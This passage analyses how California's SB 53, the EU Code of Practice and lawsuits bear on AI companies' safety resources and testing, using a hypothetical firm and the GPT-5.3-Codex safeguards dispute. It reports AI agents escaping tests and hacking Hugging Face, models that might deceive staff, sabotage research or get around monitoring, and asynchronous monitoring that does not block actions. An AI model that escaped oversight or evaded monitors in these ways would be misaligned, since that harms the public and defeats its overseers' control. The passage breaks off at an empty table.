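### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known figure for safety resources predates SB 53. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

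Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The same month, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

If those sources were right, outsiders did not learn that OpenAI had broken a public promise until the people affected had left or spoken to a reporter. The pledge was also less precise than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 later, the team's 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 2% without breaching the pledge.

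The team lasted less than one year of the four-year period, so OpenAI could also have said that most of the computing power was due later. That would be a fair answer to a complaint about the total, but a poor one to researchers who needed chips when they asked for them. Records of what the team requested and received would settle much of this.

SB 53 would have bound OpenAI to its 2023 pledge only if the company had put it in its frontier AI framework. A company that pledges a share of its computing power to safety in a blog post today is in much the same position as OpenAI was then, except that it is subject to the law's ban on false statements.

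The companies announced the staff transfer and the pauses, all of which moved resources towards safety. The account of a shortfall came from a departing team leader and anonymous sources. The public record is probably too flattering, because a company that moved 150 engineers from security to a new product would have no reason to announce it.

### What the European code requires

The European Union comes closer than California to regulating safety resources. Companies can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, commit to managing "systemic risk", a broader category than SB 53's "catastrophic risk".

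Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarizes the relevant commitment, Measure 8.2, as saying that a company should give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate human, financial and computational resources, as well as access to information. Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk the same three kinds of resources. The summary doesn't mention time, the resource Alder took from its testers.

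"Appropriate" is no more exact than Meta's "sufficient". In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting recommended 100 staff for the safety unit of the AI Office, the Commission body that receives companies' filings, and 200 in total for implementing the Act. The institute's summary of Measure 8.2 gives no staff number for companies.

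A signatory must write a framework with a high-level description of the processes and measures it uses to follow the chapter. The framework must also describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. Resources aren't listed separately among the required contents, but the general description seems broad enough to include them. METR (2025) takes that view in a template for companies, which has a section called "Allocation of appropriate resources". A company could complete that section by describing how managers set the budget, without giving the amount.

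The AI Office would see more of this than the public. Companies notify it of their frameworks and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, submit a report on each model before release. EU confidentiality rules protect what they send. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the public receives summarised versions of both documents, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessments and safeguards. A company could therefore give the AI Office information about staffing that it doesn't publish on its website.

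If Alder's head of testing had five testers and three weeks for work that needed eight, she could argue under the European commitment that her resources were inappropriate, whether or not Alder's own framework promised anything. Under SB 53, she could only point to what Alder had chosen to write.

### Why one number can mislead

Suppose the law did require a figure, and Alder reported that 3% of its staff worked on safety. Alder employs 5,000 people. Of these, 150 work on alignment, meaning research into making models do what their developers intend, and another 450 work on security and on preventing abuse of its models. Alder's safety share is 3% if it counts only the alignment staff, but 12% if it counts both groups.

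Alder could honestly report either figure. The larger one includes people who protect model weights, but also people who block spam accounts, a job that has little to do with catastrophic risk. If Alder reported 3% one year and 12% the next, it could appear to have quadrupled its effort without hiring anyone or changing anyone's job.

The share of staff who work on safety depends on the total as well as the safety count. If only 2,000 of Alder's 5,000 employees build or run AI models, and all 600 people in the broad count are among them, the share rises from 12% to 30% when only those 2,000 are counted. The California Report warned against using measures such as headcount to decide which companies a law should cover, because they may not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business. Similarly, if safety staff were measured as a share of all employees, a search engine or social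 network company with tens of thousands of other employees would appear to put less into safety than a small laboratory with an identical safety team.

Growth can also move the number of safety staff and their share of the company in opposite directions. If Alder has 200 alignment researchers and 8,000 employees a year later, it has a third more people on alignment, but their share of the company has fallen from 3% to 2.5%. A press release could cite the increase and a critic the decrease. The number of researchers is a better guide to how much work they can do, and the share is a better guide to what the company is favouring as it grows.

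Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy raises the same difficulty, because only some of that work reduces catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The number working to reduce that risk could be close to 150 or much smaller, depending on how the engineers were divided among the three areas.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

To judge whether a company had moved resources away from safety, outsiders would need a plan and a result measured in the same way. For a single release, this could fit on half a page. Alder's might look like this, with invented figures:

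| Testing for catastrophic risk | Plan when testing began | Result at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Length of testing | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Alder's own testers | 5 | 5 |
| Tester-weeks | 40 | 15 |
| Outside evaluator's access | 20 working days | 5 working days |
| Computing power for tests | 400,000 chip-hours | 150,000 chip-hours |
| Tests completed | 12 | 7 |
| Reason for the change | | To keep the launch date promised to customers |

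A reader could see at once that Alder had cut its tests. The last row would be Alder's own account of its motive, so it would need checking, but an investigator could compare the exact figures in the other rows with the company's logs.

A yearly company-wide count of staff and computing power would be more useful than a single figure for the share devoted to safety. It would list alignment, security, abuse prevention and testing separately, give the total for AI development, and explain how the company counted people who split their time between areas. If the company changed a definition, it would recalculate the previous year's figures. The disclosure of computing power that California recommended in November could supply part of the AI development total, but no safety figures.

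Companies would object that such figures expose trade secrets. This is a good objection to publishing future plans, because a rival that knew when Alder's tests would end could guess its launch date. The objection is much weaker after launch, when the date is public. Figures for computing power stay sensitive for longer, since they may show how many chips a company has. The California Report suggests giving sensitive commercial information to the government instead of the public, provided the government can keep it secure. SB 53 already has a confidential channel to OES that companies could use for this.

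Cost is a second objection. The California Report points out that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That answer is convincing for test dates, because Alder can't run an eight-week programme without a schedule, but less convincing for a company-wide safety budget, because somebody would have to divide the hours of engineers whose work serves both safety and sales.

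The same distinction matters constitutionally, because a US law that forces companies to publish statements can conflict with the right to free speech. The California Report says courts are likely to be more willing to accept such a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome to provide. The date testing stopped fits that description, but a "safety share" fits it less well because companies could reasonably dispute what to include.

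Gaming is the hardest problem to solve. A company could rename teams, assign junior staff to easy tests to raise its tester-weeks, or run pointless computations to raise its chip-hours. A company could also be punished for improving. If Alder automated half its testing and needed fewer people, its staff count would fall while its tests got better. Reporting several quantities together would make some of these tricks easier to notice. For example, a company that doubled its tester-weeks but completed no more tests would have to explain why.

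But if Alder knew that readers would compare the plan with the result, it could plan only three weeks of testing from the start, and the table would show no cut. Regulators could also require a comparison with the previous model's tests, which Alder couldn't rewrite. Alder would then have to explain why the new model needed five fewer weeks of testing, and sometimes it would have a good reason.

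## What does the ban on false statements cover?

SB 53's ban on false statements, section 22757.12(e), applies to voluntary statements as well as filings, and most public figures on safety resources come from voluntary statements. For example, the law doesn't require Alder to publish a table comparing its planned tests with the ones it ran, but if Alder published one with invented numbers, it would risk violating the ban.

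### Who and what the ban covers

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A second clause, which applies only to large frontier developers, forbids such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks.

If Alder exaggerated how many people check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the risk clause would cover that claim. It wouldn't cover a similar exaggeration about checks for bad medical advice, because that isn't a catastrophic risk. The compliance clause might cover the medical claim if Alder had promised those checks in its framework and said it had kept the promise. However, Alder could reply that the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise about medical advice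 isn't really part of it.

The compliance clause also applies to the few promises about resources in existing frameworks. If Meta refused urgent requests for more testers from its Director of Alignment and Risk, then announced that it had given the Director the "sufficient" resources its framework promises, the announcement could be misleading even without numbers.

Neither clause mentions filings, so both could cover false statements in blog posts, interviews and letters to OES as well as in system cards. For example, OpenAI wrote in a post about Astra that it had introduced universal monitoring for risky and misaligned behaviour in all agentic uses of the model, including training and evaluation. SB 53 didn't require that post, but the risk clause would probably apply if, hypothetically, the monitoring had covered only half the training runs.

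The ban probably covers social media posts too. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. If anything, Altman overstated the danger. The ban covers overstatements as well as understatements, but this one was probably not material, because OpenAI applied the High rating anyway.

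The ban is harder to apply to promises. If a company pledged 20% of its computing power to a safety team, as OpenAI did in 2023, breaking the pledge two years later would not make the original pledge false. But the pledge would have been misleading from the start if the managers who announced it had already decided to give the team less. The company would also risk violating the ban if it kept telling the public that the team was receiving its 20% while turning down the team's requests.

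### What "materially" and "misleading" add

SB 53 defines neither word. "Materially" excludes trivial errors. If Alder claimed to have 200 testers and had 198, nobody would judge its safety work differently. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. SB 53 protects the public rather than investors, so a court would have to decide whose judgement counts. According to the Legislature's findings, reporting is meant to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information", which suggests that the test should be what would matter to a reasonable official or citizen. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which should help the Attorney General in doubtful cases.

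The word "misleading" extends the ban to half-truths, which are literally true statements that create a false impression by leaving out necessary context. Suppose Alder's release report says, "Our standard test programme lasts eight weeks." That is true, but readers would naturally conclude that the new model had completed the programme, when Alder had stopped testing it after three weeks. Alder might have been safer saying nothing about the length of its tests.

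### The exception for good faith

The ban does not apply to a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The Legislature added this exception in September 2025.

Suppose Alder's spokesperson gives reporters a staffing figure that turns out to be wrong. If she took it from that month's personnel report and had no reason to doubt it, the exception probably protects Alder. If she guessed the figure but honestly believed it, she acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. If she knew the figure was wrong, Alder can't use the exception, however plausible the figure sounded. SB 53 doesn't specify whether Alder would have to prove that the exception applied or the Attorney General would have to prove that it didn't.

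The exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a company that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its framework. A company that honestly misunderstood its framework could therefore have a good defence for saying it complied, but a weaker one for failing to comply.

### Penalties and signatures

A large frontier developer that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The risk clause also binds smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section applies only to large ones. If Alder had earned $400 million last year, it could break the ban without facing that penalty.

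A developer that SB 53's penalty section does not cover might still face other legal action, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court might treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. It is uncertain whether a court would do so when the Legislature had left the developer out of the penalty section.

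SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations either. If Alder repeated one false sentence in ten blog posts, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a single violation, or $10 million if each post counted separately. One decision can also break more than one rule. If Alder skipped a test that its framework required and then claimed to have complied, it would break both its framework and the ban.

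SB 53 doesn't require anyone to certify the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summary or an incident report, or to sign any of them under penalty of perjury. By contrast, federal law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. Executives who must personally sign a report have a strong reason to ask their staff to confirm its contents in writing, and investigators can later read those confirmations. SB 53 gives executives no such reason, and its penalty falls on the company.

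### Four statements about resources

No court appears to have interpreted the ban yet. Two US Supreme Court decisions on securities law are useful analogies, though neither would bind a California court applying SB 53. Suppose Alder had to defend each of the following statements.

Alder publishes nothing about how much it spends on safety. This is almost certainly lawful, because the ban covers statements and Alder hasn't made one.

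The closest analogy is *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict sulphur in ship fuel. Investors sued, saying Macquarie hadn't told them how much this threatened its business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone doesn't violate the federal rule they sued under, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information. An omission violates that rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert.

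Alder has a stronger case than Macquarie for staying silent, because no part of SB 53 requires a budget figure. But Alder could lose that protection by disclosing only part of what happened to its budget. For example, it would be telling a half-truth if it announced in June that it had doubled its safety budget in January but didn't mention that it had cancelled the increase in March.

The statement "We devote substantial resources to safety" probably doesn't break the ban. "Substantial" has no fixed meaning, and "safety" could include a lot of work unrelated to catastrophic risk. A court would probably treat the statement as opinion or ordinary corporate self-praise.

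Opinions can still mislead, as the Court explained in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For instance, an investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is legal might assume that it consulted a lawyer.

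A reader of Alder's sentence might similarly assume that Alder had checked whether the resources were adequate for the main tests. The sentence would be much riskier if Alder's managers had just received a report that the testing team could finish only half of those tests. One employee's complaint probably wouldn't be enough, because the Court also warned that an opinion isn't misleading just because the company knew of some fact against it.

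Alder would probably break the ban if it said "200 people work on catastrophic risk" when 40 do. The statement gives a specific figure about Alder's management of catastrophic risk, and that figure is five times the true number. The error is very likely material to anyone judging Alder's safety work.

Alder's best defence would be that it used a broader definition of the team. For example, the other 160 people might be security engineers who spend part of each week protecting model weights. Readers could have judged that definition for themselves if Alder had explained it next to the figure. Alder would struggle to show good faith if it thought of the explanation only after a reporter questioned the number. An honest clerical error might qualify for the exception, but Alder would have to explain why nobody noticed that the figure was five times the team's actual size.

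Suppose Alder dropped a test but stated that **"Testing was completed under our framework."** If the framework clearly required the test, the statement is false and the compliance clause applies. Alder has also failed to comply with its framework, so the combined maximum penalty is at least $2 million. If the person who wrote the statement relied on a checklist that wrongly marked the test as finished, the exception might excuse the statement, but not the missing test.

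Whether the sentence is false depends on how Alder drafted its framework. If the framework promised only "appropriate" tests, Alder could argue that the dropped test was no longer appropriate and that the sentence was true. If it promised eight weeks of testing and Alder stopped after three, the sentence would be false. If the eight weeks appeared only in an internal plan, the sentence could be accurate without disclosing the cut.

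### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law involved a claim like the one in the last example. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity.

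The missing safeguards concerned misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), because the company didn't publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May.

| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex system card, February 2026 |
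|---|---|---|
| When does a model rated High for cybersecurity need misalignment safeguards? | "for large-scale internal deployment" | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where does long-range autonomy appear? | In the column describing the risk, not the one listing the safeguards | In the condition for needing the safeguards |
| Is the wording clear? | No comment | "ambiguous" |

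Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and therefore didn't need the misalignment safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. According to the framework's risk column, a model with strong cyber skills could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the safeguards exist to prevent that, a model without long-range autonomy arguably doesn't need them. But the safeguards column doesn't list long-range autonomy as a condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

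Two other parts of the framework are relevant here. One lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy, and calls for it if a model has High capability in any of the main risk categories. This too is ambiguous, because it could cover every High model or only those that also have long-range autonomy. The other part lists arguments that such a report might include, one of which is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in a safeguards report, rather than using it to justify not producing one. The critics' reading therefore seems more natural, though OpenAI's isn't absurd.

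The disputed requirement also complicates the critics' case because it concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, not public release. The system card indicates that OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, since it describes monitoring of all internal Codex use through the company's standard tools. But the card doesn't include the number of people who used the model, so a court might first have to decide whether this use was "large-scale".

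OpenAI was fairly open about its safeguards. It wrote in the system card that its internal monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not block actions as they happened. It also wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. It mainly disputed whether it needed such a report.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed a reasonable basis for concluding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that it had relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy or to set a threshold for it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove its claim, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing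 tasks autonomously.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattack exercises, or 80%, compared with 53% for its predecessor. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

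OpenAI's definition requires the model to be able to complete a seriously harmful operation alone, including tricking people when necessary. Being able to work for many hours isn't enough. But Apollo Research, which also tested the model, cautioned that the model's growing abilities may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was largely of that kind.

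### How ambiguity helps OpenAI

Ambiguous wording gives OpenAI a good defence against a claim that it made false statements. OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". If those include the misalignment safeguards, that phrase is wrong. But later in the card OpenAI explained how it interpreted the requirement and admitted that the text could give a different impression, so someone who read the whole card would not have been badly misled.

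The spokesperson's confidence in OpenAI's compliance resembles Omnicare's belief that its contracts were legal. If OpenAI sincerely held that view and had checked it with its Safety Advisory Group, the statement could have been reasonable even if a court later preferred the critics' reading, and SB 53's exception would probably protect it.

The timing weakens this defence somewhat. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, so it knew about the problem by the day it released the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a corrected framework first. Instead, it promised to clarify the wording in a future version.

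Other statements by OpenAI didn't include the explanation. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for software developers, said that the company's framework required additional safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and listed examples, such as training the model to refuse malicious requests and sending risky traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards protect against harmful users, not misalignment. A reader might have assumed that OpenAI had met every requirement, although OpenAI could point out that it gave only examples. It isn't clear whether a court would judge the page alone or together with the system card.

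The good-faith exception wouldn't cover a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. If the critics were right, OpenAI would be in breach even if it had honestly misread the framework, though the court might treat the violation as less severe and impose a smaller penalty. If the court found the text ambiguous, it might accept OpenAI's interpretation and find no breach.

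Vague wording can therefore make a framework harder to violate and give the company a better excuse if it later describes its compliance inaccurately.

### What officials have done since

No official is publicly known to have ruled on the Midas Project's allegation or brought a case over it. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The investigation in that headline concerned sexual images, not GPT-5.3-Codex.

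In July, after the Hugging Face breach, the Midas Project and Encode told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's unreleased models appeared to have reached Critical, the level above High in the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is one of the framework's clearest commitments to give up development time for safety, but it depends on OpenAI deciding that a model is Critical.

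Official action followed at the end of September, when California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena about cyber incidents. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from his office, describes a broad inquiry but doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. On the first page of the complaint, he cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. It is unconfirmed whether the rest of the complaint relies on SB 53 or discusses GPT-5.3-Codex.

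The lawsuit does accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. SB 53's ban might also cover such promises if OpenAI made them in 2026 and they concerned catastrophic risk. The older laws don't require Bonta to prove a link to catastrophic risk, and they let him seek more than SB 53's civil penalty. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

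In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. By the reasoning in *Macquarie*, keeping the full number private would not be misleading in itself, but it could be if OpenAI had published a smaller number and implied that it was complete.

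### Why a breach would not reveal the reason

If a court agreed with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, the ruling would establish that OpenAI used the model without safeguards that its framework required, but it might not establish why OpenAI did so.

OpenAI might have wanted to save money, since monitoring a model closely enough to stop it in time takes staff and computing power. It might also not have wanted to delay the launch until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, though a rival's launch is only weak evidence of haste. Or OpenAI's staff might have sincerely believed the safeguards weren't required and never planned to build them. In that case, OpenAI wouldn't have taken resources away from the work, because it had never assigned any.

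The system card doesn't settle this. OpenAI wrote that it had focused on misuse because it considered misuse the most immediate danger from models at this level. It reported that red teamers had spent 3,526 hours (about 88 forty-hour weeks) over two campaigns trying to defeat one of its safeguards against misuse, but it gave no comparable figure for misalignment. It also wrote that it was speeding up its work on the risks of internal use, which could mean that it had spent too little on them before or that the risks had recently grown.

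A successful lawsuit might not answer the question either, because the Attorney General can show that a company broke its framework without proving a motive. Motive might come up when the court decides how severe the violation was, but a settlement could end the case before then.

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta blaming the Hugging Face breach on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". To support a similar claim about motive in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, he would need something like an internal estimate that the misalignment safeguards would take another month, and a message from a manager deciding to launch without them.

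## Who can check the filings?

Employees can reveal things that a filing wouldn't include and an outsider wouldn't think to ask for, such as a message they received from a manager ordering a launch without promised safeguards. The Attorney General can demand records once he suspects a problem. If the law required audits, an auditor could examine records before anyone was suspicious.

### What employees may report

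SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Alder's head of testing and her five testers fit that description. The finance manager who set the testing budget and the product manager who chose the launch date probably don't. The law thus protects the people affected by a cut to testing better than the people who decide on it or keep the accounts.

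A covered employee may report to the Attorney General (including through the office's whistleblower hotline), a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Alder can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. The list doesn't include journalists, so even if SB 53 had been in force in 2024, it would not have protected anyone for telling Fortune that OpenAI had turned down its safety team's requests for chips.

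The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Thin staffing by itself is neither a violation nor such a danger.

Suppose Alder's head of testing wants to report that she had five testers and three weeks for a programme that needed eight weeks. If Alder promised eight weeks in its framework, she can report a violation. She can also report one if the framework doesn't specify a length but Alder falsely announced that the new model had completed eight weeks of tests for catastrophic risk. In both cases the test schedule would be her main evidence.

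If Alder made no promises or claims, she would have to base her report on the danger itself. Saying that her team is short of testers would probably be too general. Her case would be much stronger if she could say that the team had stopped testing before finding out whether the model could help design a pathogen, and that the early results were alarming. But the cancelled tests are the ones most likely to have revealed a specific danger, so a large cut to testing could leave her with less to report than a small one.

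California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency, including those outside SB 53's covered group. SB 53 leaves those rights intact. Alder's product manager would therefore be protected for reporting a broken promise of eight weeks, but SB 53 would not protect the manager for reporting a danger that broke no rule. SB 53 also does not protect contractors, so a testing firm's staff could see the same cut as Alder's testers without the same protection for reporting it.

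If Alder fired its head of testing after she made a protected report, she could sue. She would have to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. Alder would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court could award her legal fees or issue a temporary order while the case continued.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel through which covered employees can report what they believe in good faith to be a danger or violation of the kinds described above. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

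Alder's directors might learn this way that testing had stopped five weeks early, when they had heard it was complete. But a quarterly update could easily arrive after the launch. Managers might also guess who had complained, because the team has only five testers and their head.

The public would learn much less. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, although the Attorney General or OES may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. From 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual summary of the reports he has reviewed. The summary might mention complaints about unfinished tests, but it probably wouldn't name Alder or give the number of weeks.

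### What the Attorney General can obtain

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach by early September 2026. At the end of that month, his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement doesn't name the law behind the investigation. It lists two new laws on chatbots and toys that the office is ready to enforce, but doesn't mention SB 53.

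The legal basis became clearer when Bonta sued in November under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which is often used to protect consumers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. As of December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have announced any action under SB 53.

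The Attorney General of California alleges in the complaint that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies were also in the framework OpenAI published in May, the same conduct could have violated SB 53. But a company may have many internal policies that its statutory framework doesn't include, so the allegation doesn't establish a violation of SB 53.

Investigators can ask for far more than SB 53 requires a company to file. They can subpoena internal records before the state sues. During a lawsuit, the state can also obtain documents and sworn testimony from the company through discovery. In a case about Alder's testing, Bonta could seek the original eight-week plan, the testers' timesheets, refused requests for staff, and the messages about the launch date, which together could show which resources Alder moved and why.

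The state can have trouble getting records even with a subpoena. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. None of those is likely to be a staffing plan or a safety budget. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times. A briefing can explain a decision, but it is a poor substitute for records made at the time of the decision.

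Myrow also spoke to Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, who thought discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautioned that court cases reveal this information only if the parties don't settle before trial. Even without a settlement, a judge can restrict publication of trade secrets, so state lawyers may learn about OpenAI's budgets without the public seeing them.

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach. Such demands may matter because SB 53 doesn't require Alder to keep an internal project plan after a launch. But once Alder expects a lawsuit in which the plan would be relevant, a court could penalize it for destroying the plan.

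The state also needs people who can understand the records. The law firm briefing *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (Jenner & Block, 2025) reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff might notice, for example, that computing power a company had recorded as safety work was used for ordinary product tests.

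But an investigator needs a reason to start. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which reported the attack publicly. If Alder quietly cut its tests and the model harmed nobody, Bonta would probably have no reason to send a subpoena unless an employee contacted him.

### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

Bonta also has a connection to OpenAI that he doesn't have to most developers, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2025 needed him and Delaware's attorney general not to block its plan to restructure its business. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported that the two officials spent months reviewing the plan. In a letter that September, they told OpenAI that neither it nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety.

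The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's revised restructuring plan to proceed in October 2025 after the company accepted conditions. One requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Another preserves the nonprofit safety committee's power to halt a release.

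The first condition is unusually close to a rule about safety resource trade-offs. If the directors shortened a safety test to increase profits, they would seem to breach the condition, even if OpenAI's framework set no minimum length for the test. But a board may never see the schedule for an individual test, and managers can shorten one without asking the board. The condition also governs what directors may consider, so proving a breach would require evidence of their reasons. It is unconfirmed whether the agreement gives Bonta regular access to OpenAI's safety budgets, staffing plans or launch schedules.

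### What auditors would examine

SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Two California laws from September 2026 prepare for audits but apparently don't require frontier developers to undergo them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither description mentions a duty to examine a developer's resources.

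Other states may go further than California. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill included independent audits, but it is unconfirmed whether the final law kept them. It is also unconfirmed whether any auditors in either state must look at budgets, staff or test schedules.

Even without an express duty to examine resources, an auditor might have to do so to check a particular promise. If Alder's framework promised eight weeks of testing, an auditor would check the test logs and find that Alder had stopped after three. If the framework promised "appropriate" testing, the auditor might only confirm that someone at Alder had judged three weeks appropriate. Meta's promise of "sufficient" resources for its Director of Alignment and Risk falls between the two, since an auditor could at least ask the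 Director what resources they had requested and received.

Auditors also depend on the companies they assess. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) notes that outside evaluations require company data that developers may be reluctant to share. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. An auditor who hopes for another contract might hesitate to report that it had too little time. When METR and Redwood reviewed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's conditions kept them from judging the company's safeguards.

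### Which reforms would reveal resource decisions

Most reforms proposed in the second half of 2026 respond to AI agents escaping from tests, but some would also reveal how companies use their resources.

| Proposal | Proposed by | What it could reveal about resources |
|---|---|---|
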